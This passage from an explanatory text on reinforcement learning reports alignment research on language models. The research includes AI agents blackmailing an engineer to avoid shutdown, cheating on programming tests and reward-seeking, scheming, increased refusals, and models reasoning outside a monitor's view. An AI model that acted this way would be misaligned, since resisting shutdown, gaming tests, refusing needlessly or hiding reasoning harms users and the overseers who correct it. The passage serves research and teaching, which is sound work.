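Very little work optimises three of these properties, and no method that trains for all four and measures each appears to have been published. Sharma and colleagues come close to optimising three, if coping with new preferences counts as both generalisation and robustness. Heck and colleagues' framework could in principle cover a readable policy that works in every listed environment and treats two districts alike, since a rule requiring the same action in both districts has the same form as the beetle's rule about floor colours. They don't present it as a fairness method, and it needs a complete model of the task.

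For now, an engineer who wants all four properties has to combine separate methods and measure each one again on the finished system. Adding a shield to the van's policy might prevent accidents by blocking the bridge in high winds. But it would also delay parcels for the hill, so the policy might no longer meet its fairness limit.

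## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

A language model is also a policy, whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token (a word or part of a word). An episode is usually one answer or one task. Companies first train the model to predict text, then adjust its behaviour in post-training. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, lists three methods: supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example answers; training on human preferences; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. For a language model, generalisation means behaving well in subjects and tasks that post-training did not cover. Robustness means still behaving well when a user writes a hostile prompt or somebody trains the model further towards harm. Fairness concerns how well the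 model serves different users, including those with minority preferences. Explainability depends largely on whether people can follow the reasoning the model writes out, and whether that reasoning shows how it reached its answer.

### Rewarding fifteen traits in 5 percent of training

In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested whether a small amount of training on good behaviour would carry over to unrelated tasks. They described fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and planning for what could go wrong. A language model then generated difficult conversations, each combining a trait with one of twelve domains, such as health, law or engineering. In one, a director wants brighter status lights on 620 warehouse robots before a visit in 50 minutes, but the brightness is fixed in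 the firmware. Each conversation came with grading criteria. For this one, a good answer includes the least risky workable plan, the conditions for aborting the update, and the remaining risk.

Two of the traits resemble properties covered earlier. "Universalizable fairness" means applying standards that would still look fair if the people involved swapped identities. "Metacognitive transparency" means making assumptions, uncertainty and corrections visible. Both traits concern the content of an answer, so a high fairness score does not show that the model serves different groups of users equally well.

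The researchers trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computation. The baseline used only standard reinforcement-learning data. For the other model, they replaced 5 percent of that data with the trait conversations. On new conversations of the same kind, the baseline's average score was 0.406 and the trait-trained model's was 0.607. The trait-trained model scored higher on fairness (0.764 versus 0.532) and transparency (0.467 versus 0.323).

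The more important tests used evaluations that others had built for other purposes, such as detecting deception or cheating on programming tasks. In a separate experiment, the 5 percent consisted only of health conversations, and the researchers tested the model in areas other than health.

| Training and test | Evaluations that improved | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| All traits and domains, all outside evaluations | 44 of 53 | +9.1 |
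| The same model, only evaluations based on real use | 14 of 16 | +3.6 |
| Health conversations only, non-health evaluations | 17 of 19 | +11.3 |

The averages include the evaluations that got worse. Of the 53 changes in the first row, 30 were statistically significant improvements and three were significant regressions. The health-only model had 14 significant improvements and one significant regression. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. A more general score for avoiding misaligned behaviour rose only from 0.840 to 0.877, an increase that could be due to chance. A model trained without any health or science conversations still improved on health evaluations.

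Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that behaviours such as admitting a medical error and refusing to cheat on a programming test partly depend on the same underlying tendencies. If so, models that do well on one alignment evaluation should tend to do well on others. The average correlation between pairs of evaluations was 0.107 across 13 OpenAI models and 33 evaluations. This is higher than the researchers got by shuffling the scores at random, but it is weak, so most of what each evaluation measures is specific to that evaluation.

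### Other explanations and the measured costs

To check whether the gains came from the reward or from the conversations themselves, the researchers trained a third model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten outside evaluations, while the trait reward produced significant gains on seven of them, which is good evidence that the reward mattered.

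The trait-trained model also refused more often, which can raise a safety score without improving the answers. It refused 23.9 percent of the time on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2 percent for the baseline, and 2.7 percent of the time in everyday conversations, compared with 1.5 percent. The researchers therefore compared scores only on questions that both models answered. The trait-trained model did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by 0.11 on average, but seven of the 20 test the trained traits directly. On the other 13, the average gain was 0.06, and it disappeared on the two that test for deception in reasoning and for scheming. Refusals do not explain the overall result, but they seem to matter a lot on some evaluations.

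Another possibility is that the model learned to recognise tests. The evaluations based on real use make this less likely to be the full explanation, since their prompts do not look like artificial tests. The average gain on these evaluations was also smaller, at 3.6 points, so the overall average may overstate the benefit in ordinary use.

The researchers found no loss of capability. The trait-trained model scored 76.2 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 71.5 percent for the baseline. On the software tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, it scored 30.5 percent against 23.4. It also scored higher in competition mathematics (71.0 against 66.2) and in following instructions (17.6 against 16.4), although both differences could be due to chance. The clearest measured drawback was that the model refused more often, and ordinary users will find some of these additional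 refusals unhelpful.

### Hostile prompts and harmful fine-tuning

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested robustness by starting each conversation with a persona prompt, which told the model what kind of character to adopt. They averaged the scores over five health and mental-health evaluations.

| Persona prompt | Baseline | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Gives bad medical advice | 0.144 | 0.336 |
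| Gives forbidden mental-health answers | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Gives careful medical advice | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The bad medical persona lowered the baseline's score by 0.251 and the trait-trained model's by 0.119. The careful persona raised both scores by about 0.09, so the trait-trained model had not simply become less responsive to instructions. But these prompts were fixed, and a search for more damaging ones might lower the scores further.

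They also fine-tuned two models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice, then tested their behaviour outside medicine. Earlier work had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave much more widely, an effect known as emergent misalignment. On three general alignment evaluations, a model that had received no reinforcement learning lost 0.36, 0.46 and 0.27, while the trait-trained model lost 0.08, 0.07 and 0.16. The difference could come from the trait reward or from reinforcement learning in general. Running the same test on the baseline used elsewhere, which had received reinforcement learning, would help to separate the two.

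### When training does not carry over

Anthropic's experiments show that suppressing a model's bad behaviour in a test can leave it largely intact elsewhere. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used fictional scenarios in which an AI agent could pursue its goal unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 acted unethically 22 percent of the time.

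The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 scenarios similar to the test, in which the AI behaved well, but this reduced the rate of misbehaviour only to 15 percent. They then generated new responses to these scenarios with instructions that encouraged the AI to discuss its values and ethical reasoning. Training on the best set of responses reduced the rate to about 3 percent, and a larger set of 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1 percent. But training on scenarios like the test did not improve results on separate automated audits, which look for misbehaviour in a wider range of situations. A developer who relied only on the original test would have concluded that the problem was almost solved.

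Another dataset contained conversations in which an AI advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. A model trained on only 3 million tokens of these conversations did as well on the original test as one trained on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and did better on an audit. The results depended on the quality of the advice. In the final step of preparing the data, Claude revised each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19 percent, not much better than with no such training.

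Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning because it is faster to test, though Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning. They also trained some models on documents about the constitution before reinforcement learning, and the benefits lasted through it. When they added descriptions of software tools that were of no use in the training tasks, the models improved slightly but significantly faster on the blackmail and sabotage tests, which suggests that variety in training matters.

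In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often work only in narrow contexts. The failure of the test-like scenarios fits this account, but the OpenAI results show that poor generalisation is not inevitable. The two projects used different models, training methods and evaluations, so comparing them cannot establish which difference mattered. One plausible explanation is that grading judgement in varied situations teaches something more general than demonstrating how to avoid one kind of trap.

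Training aimed at benchmarks can also improve a model's behaviour outside them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods for ten alignment problems, such as deception and sycophancy. Each agent worked on one problem and tried to improve a model's scores on several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving its general capability. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with multi-turn conversations, and on larger models. They beat methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Anthropic notes that the project did not test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

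It is still hard to predict which traits will change together. A research group fine-tuned models to show more or less of each of 24 tendencies and measured the effect on all 24. The group also invited outsiders to predict the results, as megasilverfist (2026) reports in *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)*. The best prediction scored 0.30 or 0.36, depending on how the group treated blank entries, where 0 means no useful information and 0.85 was the highest achievable score. These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so the pattern might differ in reinforcement learning.

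Economic theory gives one reason why good training may look exaggerated. Gao and Wolitzky (2026), in *Training for Alignment*, model an agent whose bias shifts in response to training in some situations and then affects its actions in the rest. In a simplified example, a trainer wants an action of 0 everywhere, but the agent prefers 1. The trainer can set the action in a fifth of situations. Elsewhere, the agent's action becomes 80 percent of its old preference plus 20 percent of the trained action:

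- If the trainer teaches 0, the agent chooses 0.8 elsewhere. The average squared error is 0.8 × 0.8² = 0.512.
- If the trainer teaches −0.5, the agent chooses 0.7 elsewhere. The average squared error is 0.2 × 0.5² + 0.8 × 0.7² = 0.442.

Overcorrection makes outcomes worse in the trained situations but better overall. For a language model, overcorrection might mean excessive caution in the trained situations. Gao and Wolitzky also show that this advantage vanishes if the bias can vary arbitrarily between situations. The trainer should then concentrate on the situations where correct behaviour is worth most in itself.

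### How a trait spreads without being rewarded

Like the agent in the CoinRun example of goal misgeneralisation, language models can pick up habits that merely coincide with the reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more or less common. It is meant to help developers find the source of an unwanted trait and change the training that produces it, instead of only suppressing the trait.

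A separate paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), explains one such pressure with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, applied to answers to a single prompt, the equation is

$$\Delta \bar{s} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, s)}{\bar{w}}.$$

Here $s$ is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if not. Training multiplies each answer's probability by its factor $w$, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. Bars denote averages over the model's current answers, and $\Delta \bar{s}$ is the change in the share of answers with the trait. The covariance is positive if answers with the trait tend to have larger $w$.

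Rewarding a language model only for correctness can also make it express confidence more often, if its confident answers are more likely to be correct. Suppose a model expresses no doubt in 20 percent of its answers to a question, and 70 percent of these confident answers are correct, compared with 50 percent of the others. Each update multiplies the probability of a correct answer by 1.2 and that of a wrong one by 0.8. The average factor is 1.08 for confident answers and 1.00 for the others. After rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1, the share of confident answers rises to 0.2 × 1.08 / 1.016, or 21.3 percent.

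Confident answers spread more slowly as wrong answers disappear. Before training, 14 percent of all answers were confident and correct, and 40 percent were correct but expressed doubt. If training continues until every answer is correct, the share of confident answers approaches 14/54, or 26 percent. If the model had never given a confident answer before training, there would be no confident answers to reinforce, and the share would stay at zero.

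*Trait Hitchhiking* tests this in a small system with a separate probability for each answer, and the equation tracks the trait closely. The paper then examines small language models, whose answers depend on shared weights. Reinforcing confidence on one question can therefore also increase it on others.

This mechanism may help explain OpenAI's comparison of rewards. The trait reward directly favoured answers with the traits. The general helpfulness reward would have done little to spread the traits if answers with them were not much more likely to earn it.

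One worrying trait that could spread in this way is reward-seeking, in which a model aims for a high score from its grader instead of doing the intended task. Apollo Research and OpenAI test for this by giving a model documents that describe the preferences of its grader and of someone else, such as its users, and measuring whose preferences it follows after different amounts of reinforcement learning. vigji (2026) tried to replicate their result on the open model Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning therefore may not produce this trait in every model.

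### Combining several rewards

A weighted rubric is a common way to reward several qualities. A grader, often another language model, checks an answer against a list of criteria, and the reward is the share of points earned. Suppose a rubric for medical answers gives 5 points for correct facts, 3 for stating uncertainty and 2 for plain language. A correct, plain answer that states no uncertainty gets 0.7. A plain answer that states uncertainty but gets the facts wrong still gets 0.5. As with other weighted sums, a firm requirement, such as not revealing a patient's records, needs a separate limit.

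The training algorithm can also change how much each reward matters. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used relative of PPO, generates several answers to the same prompt and calculates each answer's advantage from its reward $R_i$:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}.$$

This can erase useful differences if an engineer adds up several rewards first. GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation), which NVIDIA researchers introduced in 2026, applies the formula to each reward separately and then adds the results. In this invented example, the model gives two answers to each of two prompts:

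| Prompt | Answer | Correct | Fair | Advantage from the total | Sum of separate advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | B | 1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | C | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | D | 1 | 1 | +1 | +2 |

Answer D is both correct and fair, while answer B is only correct. If the engineer adds up the rewards before computing advantages, both answers get the same advantage. Computing an advantage for each reward and then adding them gives D twice the advantage of B. GDPO then rescales all the advantages in the batch, which preserves this ratio.

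Separate normalisation also prevents a reward from dominating just because its scale is larger. A reward that runs from 0 to 100 and one that runs from 0 to 1 can have a similar influence, and the engineer can then weight them by importance. But the method can exaggerate trivial differences. If two answers score 0.50 and 0.51 for readability, they get advantages of −1 and +1, just as they would with scores of 0 and 1. An engineer can avoid this by rounding the scores or ignoring very small differences.

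### Raters who disagree

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model is then trained to produce answers with high predicted reward. A single reward model can hide disagreement among raters. Suppose 80 percent of raters prefer long answers to short ones nine times out of ten, and the other 20 percent prefer short ones equally often. In the combined data, long answers win 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 percent of comparisons. A model that maximises the resulting reward will give everyone long answers.

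Chakraborty and colleagues introduced MaxMin-RLHF in 2024 to address this. Their method sorts raters into groups with similar preferences, learns a separate reward model for each group, and maximises the reward of the worst-off group, following the max-min rule from the discussion of fairness. They reported that it improved results for minority groups by more than 33 percent without making the majority worse off.

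In another invented example, the groups give these rewards to three styles of answer:

| Style | Majority (80%) | Minority (20%) | Weighted average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 9 | 2 | 7.6 | 2 |
| Medium | 7 | 6 | 6.8 | 6 |
| Short | 3 | 8 | 4.0 | 3 |

The average favours long answers, while max-min favours medium ones. The majority loses 2 and the minority gains 4.

However, comparisons between answers do not determine the zero point of each group's scale. If the engineer adds 6 to all the minority's rewards, its predicted choices stay the same because the differences between answers are unchanged. But the lowest group reward is now 8 for long answers and 7 for medium ones, so max-min picks long answers. Engineers therefore have to set a common reference point, for example by giving the same standard answer a reward of zero in every group. The choice of reference can determine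 which group counts as worst off.

When users' preferences are known, the system can often avoid the compromise by giving short answers to those who prefer them and long answers to the rest. A compromise is necessary when preferences are unknown or when everyone must receive the same answer.

### Reasoning that people can check

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. A monitor, which can be a person or another model, reads these steps for signs of misbehaviour. Jagadeesh and colleagues measured monitorability by multiplying the share of misbehaviour the monitor catches by the share of acceptable behaviour it does not flag. If both shares are 90 percent, the score is 0.81.

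In this study, trait training did not make the model harder to monitor. Its monitorability score rose from 0.740 to 0.907 on a test for scheming, from 0.858 to 0.888 on one for deceptive tool use, and from 0.513 to 0.561 on impossible programming tasks. The rate of misbehaviour on the scheming test also fell, from 68.0 to 39.4 percent. If the model had only learned to hide its misbehaviour, its monitorability should have declined.

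Developers can also train models to write answers that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether solutions to school-level mathematics problems were correct. They then trained a larger model in an honest role, writing correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and a deceptive role, writing wrong ones that would fool it. They retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process. People with limited time became better at judging the solutions written in the honest role. But the larger model's accuracy improved less than when the researchers rewarded only correctness, a shortfall they call a legibility tax.

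Whether greater legibility is worth the loss of accuracy depends on how many errors people catch. Suppose a model trained only for accuracy gets 10 percent of its answers wrong and readers notice half of these errors, which leaves undetected errors in 5 percent of answers. A more legible model gets 15 percent wrong, but readers notice four fifths of the errors, which leaves 3 percent. The legible model is safer if someone checks every answer, but if nobody does, it is just less accurate.

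Even clear reasoning is of limited use if it omits the steps that determine the answer. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. An OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), found that models become better at reasoning without writing it down as pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, improves. The results for trait training are consistent with this because they compared two models with the same pretraining. A developer can preserve monitorability during post-training and still find that the next generation is harder to monitor.

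## Choosing between policies that score differently on several measures

An engineer who has trained several policies rarely finds that one of them is best on every measure. The choice then depends on facts, such as how often attacks happen, and on how bad people consider each kind of failure. The following procedure keeps the two visible:

1. Before testing, list the measures that matter and set a minimum for each one that has a level nobody may go below.
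2. Discard every policy that misses a minimum.
3. Discard every policy that is dominated, meaning that another candidate matches or beats it on every measure and beats it on at least one. The policies left form the Pareto front.
4. State the stakes: how often each condition will occur and how much each result is worth. Choose the policy that does best on those terms.
5. Check whether measurement error could change the choice, and collect more data if it could.

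### Five policies for a four-legged robot

Li and colleagues measured these average returns on the simulated robot Ant, with an attack budget of 0.15:

| Training | Natural return | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5,381 | −3,107 |
| SA-Reg | 5,367 | 2,355 |
| BARPO | 5,024 | 2,825 |
| RADIAL | 4,358 | 2,364 |
| WocaR | 4,069 | 1,830 |

BARPO beats RADIAL and WocaR on both measures, so the operator can rule those two out. If the operator requires a worst-case return of at least 2,500, only BARPO is left. If the operator also requires a natural return of at least 5,200, no policy qualifies, and someone has to relax a requirement or train more candidates.

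With no minimums, the choice depends on the share $p$ of episodes in which an attacker strikes. The expected return is

$$(1-p)\,J_{\text{natural}} + p\,J_{\text{worst}}.$$

SA-Reg's natural return is 14 points lower than PPO's, but its return under attack is 5,462 points higher, so it is the better choice when $p$, the share of episodes attacked, exceeds 14/5,476, or about 0.3 percent. BARPO's natural return is 343 points lower than SA-Reg's and its return under attack is 470 points higher, so it is better than SA-Reg only when $p$ exceeds 343/813, or about 42 percent. SA-Reg is the best choice for an operator who expects attacks in a tenth of episodes, because it would average 5,066, compared with 4,804 for BARPO and 4,532 for PPO.

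This formula treats a loss of 1,000 points as equally bad wherever it happens. Suppose a robot running backwards under attack also wrecks itself, and the operator values the robot at 100,000 points. SA-Reg is then a better choice than PPO once attacks occur in 0.013 percent of episodes.

The worst-case column also does not show which attack produced each figure. SA-Reg has a higher return than BARPO without an attack and under five of the six attacks that Li and colleagues tried. Under SA-RL, for example, its return is 4,227 and BARPO's is 3,367. BARPO does better only under PA-AD, which uses the policy's gradients. An operator who was confident that nobody could obtain the network's weights or build a close enough copy of the network might reasonably leave PA-AD out, and SA-Reg would then dominate BARPO.

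Whether PPO is on the Pareto front depends on which other policies it is compared with. Li and colleagues also tested worst-case training with the ordinary PPO objective added, and the resulting policy dominates PPO on Ant. Its worst-case return was 1,185, and the percentages they report imply a natural return of about 5,390.

### Which differences could be chance

Each of these returns is an average over 50 episodes. Li and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1,308 for PPO's natural return. Dividing this by the square root of the number of episodes gives the standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the average. For PPO it is $1{,}308/\sqrt{50} \approx 185$, far more than its lead of 14 over SA-Reg. The standard error of the difference between two policies' average returns is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, and a 95 percent confidence interval extends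 about twice that on either side of the difference.

| Comparison | Difference | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| PPO over SA-Reg, natural | 14 | −350 to 378 |
| SA-Reg over BARPO, natural | 343 | 301 to 385 |
| BARPO over SA-Reg, worst case | 470 | −26 to 966 |
| BARPO over RADIAL, worst case | 461 | 251 to 671 |

The data do not establish that PPO beats SA-Reg without an attack. The evidence is solid for discarding RADIAL and for SA-Reg's lead over BARPO without an attack. BARPO's worst-case lead over SA-Reg is less certain because SA-Reg's returns under PA-AD varied so much, with a standard deviation of 1,620. If the true lead is 966, BARPO becomes the better choice once $p$ reaches 26 percent rather than 42 percent. If SA-Reg is slightly ahead in the worst case, BARPO is never the better choice. Running 200 episodes instead of 50 would halve the interval and take little compute,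 because no policy has to be retrained.

Uncertainty also matters when checking whether a policy meets a minimum score. BARPO's worst-case return of 2,825 has an interval of roughly 2,615 to 3,035, so it has not clearly met a requirement of 2,700. A cautious operator can require the lower end of the interval to meet the minimum.

These intervals describe the one network that Li and colleagues selected for each method, not the variation between training runs. They are enough for a company that will deploy one of these networks, but a company that plans to train its own policy with the same method also needs to know that variation.

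### How many training runs

Training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce policies that perform very differently. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. In a pendulum swing-up task, 30 percent of the runs failed. In a task where a two-legged robot has to stand, average returns ranged from about 200 to 900 out of 1,000.

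The usual error bars can hide such failures. Suppose seven of ten runs score 800 and three score 0. The mean is 560 and the standard deviation is 386, so a plot of the mean plus or minus one standard deviation covers 174 to 946 and leaves out every failed run. A plot of the mean plus or minus one standard error covers 438 to 682, a range that contains no runs. With more runs, the standard error shrinks towards zero, although 30 percent of runs still fail.

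Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile scores across runs, divided by the range of possible scores. On 21 tasks this averaged 29 percent for PPO and 12 percent for TD-MPC, which plans with a learned model of the environment. They left out 27 other tasks on which at least one of the four algorithms compared did badly even in its good runs, because an algorithm that always fails looks consistent. Their measure needs many runs, since with only ten the 5th percentile is roughly the worst run's score.

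Most researchers lack the computing power for 100 runs, so Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, looked for statistics that work with fewer. They ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew small samples from those runs to imitate a typical paper, which used three to ten runs. The median score across games, then a standard summary, needed 50 to 100 runs to be reliable. The interquartile mean, which here averages the middle half of the scores from all runs and games, needed far fewer.

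To get a confidence interval, they use a stratified bootstrap:

1. For each task, draw as many runs as there are, at random and with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
2. Compute the interquartile mean of the drawn runs across all tasks.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

The intervals were about right with ten runs per task but too narrow with three. Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how likely one algorithm is to beat another on a randomly chosen task. For several methods reported to improve on an earlier one on the Procgen games, this probability was only 50 to 70 percent, compared with 50 percent for two identical methods.

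The interquartile mean is a good way to compare how well methods usually work, but it can leave out every failed run. Anyone who will train a policy only once should therefore also check the 5th percentile or the worst run.

The engineer should resample whole policies, keeping each one's natural and worst-case return together, and recompute the Pareto front for every sample. This gives the share of samples in which each method is on the front. A method that is on the front in 55 percent of samples needs more runs before anyone discards it or relies on it.

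### Comparing whole fronts

Researchers usually compare sets of policies by hypervolume, which with two measures is an area. The choice of reference point can decide the winner, even between sets that contain a single policy each:

| Reference point (natural, worst case) | SA-Reg, in millions | BARPO, in millions |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 12.6 | 14.2 |
| 4,000, −4,000 | 8.7 | 7.0 |

For the first figure, the area is 5,367 × 2,355. Moving the reference point to a natural return of 4,000 makes SA-Reg's lead of 343 a large part of the remaining width, so SA-Reg scores higher. Researchers should fix the reference point before they see the results, and report whether other reasonable points would change the order. A method can also gain hypervolume from trade-offs that a particular user would never choose. A user who has already chosen $p$ = 10 percent should instead compare the best expected return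 in each set.

### Why benchmark results do not add up to a ranking

Good statistics can establish that one method beats another on a benchmark, but not that it will do so on a reader's own problem. In *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, Vinitsky (2026) argues that this is why variants of PPO are still heavily used after a decade. Better algorithms may well exist, on this account, but the field has no agreed procedure for turning benchmark results into a ranking that people believe. Hardly anyone cares about Atari scores for their own sake. Papers imply that their gains will carry over to some unnamed problem, but readers cannot check this. PPO has succeeded in games, robotics and language models, so choosing it is sensible even if a newer method scores higher. Vinitsky contrasts RL with computer vision, where the ImageNet benchmark was interesting in itself and similar enough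 to other problems to stand in for them.

*Can we hop in general?* (2024) uses the simulated Hopper robot to show that the choice of benchmark changes how researchers judge algorithms. Korkmaz found that algorithm rankings obtained with plentiful training data do not necessarily hold when data are scarce.

Vinitsky proposes testing on a very large number of benchmarks and keeping changes that improve on the previous best under an explicit ranking rule. Fast simulators such as PufferLib make this feasible for an ordinary paper. Vinitsky concedes that the benchmarks would still be substitutes for the real problem, and that fast simulators favour algorithms that need many simulated steps over those that use more computation to learn from each step.

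Choosing a rule for ranking algorithms across several benchmarks is difficult. Suppose three benchmarks rank algorithms X, Y and Z in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY. X beats Y on two of the three, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two, so a majority vote has no winner. Averaging the scores avoids this cycle, but the result then depends on how each benchmark's scores are scaled.

The argument is weaker for someone with a specific task. A warehouse operator knows where the robot will work, and can test candidate policies in a simulation of that warehouse or in supervised trials on the floor. Published rankings then only help the operator decide which methods to try.

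### Keeping the final test separate

A measure stops being a fair test once anyone has used it to train or choose a policy. One reason is that the policy with the highest score may owe its lead to luck. If 20 policies are equally good and each measured return has a standard error of 100, the highest measured return will be about 187 points above the true return on average. Testing the chosen policy on new episodes removes this bias.

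Testing on new episodes does not help if training has fitted the policy to the measure itself. SA-Reg and BARPO both train against the kind of false observation that the MAD attack searches for. On Ant, MAD lowers SA-Reg's score by 253 points and BARPO's by 181, whereas PA-AD lowers them by 3,012 and 2,199. An evaluator who reported only MAD would be testing how well training had met its own objective. Anthropic had the same problem when it trained on scenarios similar to its test. Misbehaviour on the test nearly disappeared, but results on separate audits did not improve.

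A test can be too easy even when its data are properly separated from the training data. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared language models trained by reinforcement learning on a benchmark's training questions with models trained directly on its test questions. The two scored nearly the same. A high score on such a test mostly confirms that the model has learned that kind of question, so the final test has to use different kinds of questions from those in training.

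An engineer therefore needs material for training, material for choosing between candidates, and material that stays sealed until the choice is made. What to seal differs by property:

- For generalisation, seal some levels and at least one kind of change, such as snow if training varied only traffic.
- For robustness, reserve a type of attack, and train new attackers of that type against the chosen policy.
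- For fairness, seal the records of some people in every group, and check finer groups and a second fairness measure that training did not use. Leaving a vulnerable group out of training just to keep the test clean would be wrong, so any group known to be at risk belongs in both.
- For explainability, recruit readers who did not help to design the explanation and have not seen this policy, and give them new situations to predict. Readers learn as they go, so each can take part in only one final test.

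If a policy fails the final test and the engineer changes it in response, the sealed material has become part of development. The next final test needs fresh material, so it helps to prepare several sets at the start and record when somebody opens each one.

### What to report and who sets the minimums

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a format for documenting such systems. A Reward Report records what the designers meant to optimise and why, who has a stake in the system, and how the designers evaluated it and will maintain it. The team updates the report as the system changes, which matters for reinforcement learning because a deployed policy can alter its surroundings. For example, a lending rule alters who qualifies for the next loan.

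For a choice between policies, a useful report would also contain:

- the exact version tested, including any shield and whether it samples its actions or takes the most probable one;
- the minimums, the date on which they were set, and every later change with its reason;
- results for all serious candidates on all measures, including those the team rejected;
- the number of training runs and episodes, with intervals and the worst results;
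- the assumed stakes, and the values at which the choice would change, such as the 42 percent for Ant;
- which tests the team used during development and which it kept sealed.

As with welfare functions, engineers should not choose the minimums alone. The people exposed to a harm, such as warehouse workers at risk of collisions, should have a say in its limit, along with the operator, whose costs rise with caution, and any regulator or insurer responsible for the result. Setting the limits before testing stops a team from adjusting them to fit its favourite policy.

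A limit set before seeing the results can also be a poor one. A minimum worst-case return of 2,400 would exclude SA-Reg for falling 45 points short, which is well within the measurement error, and would lower the operator's return by 343 points in every episode without an attack. The people who set the limit may reasonably want to reconsider it after seeing these figures. That decision should be theirs, and if they change the limit, the report should give both the original and the revised values.
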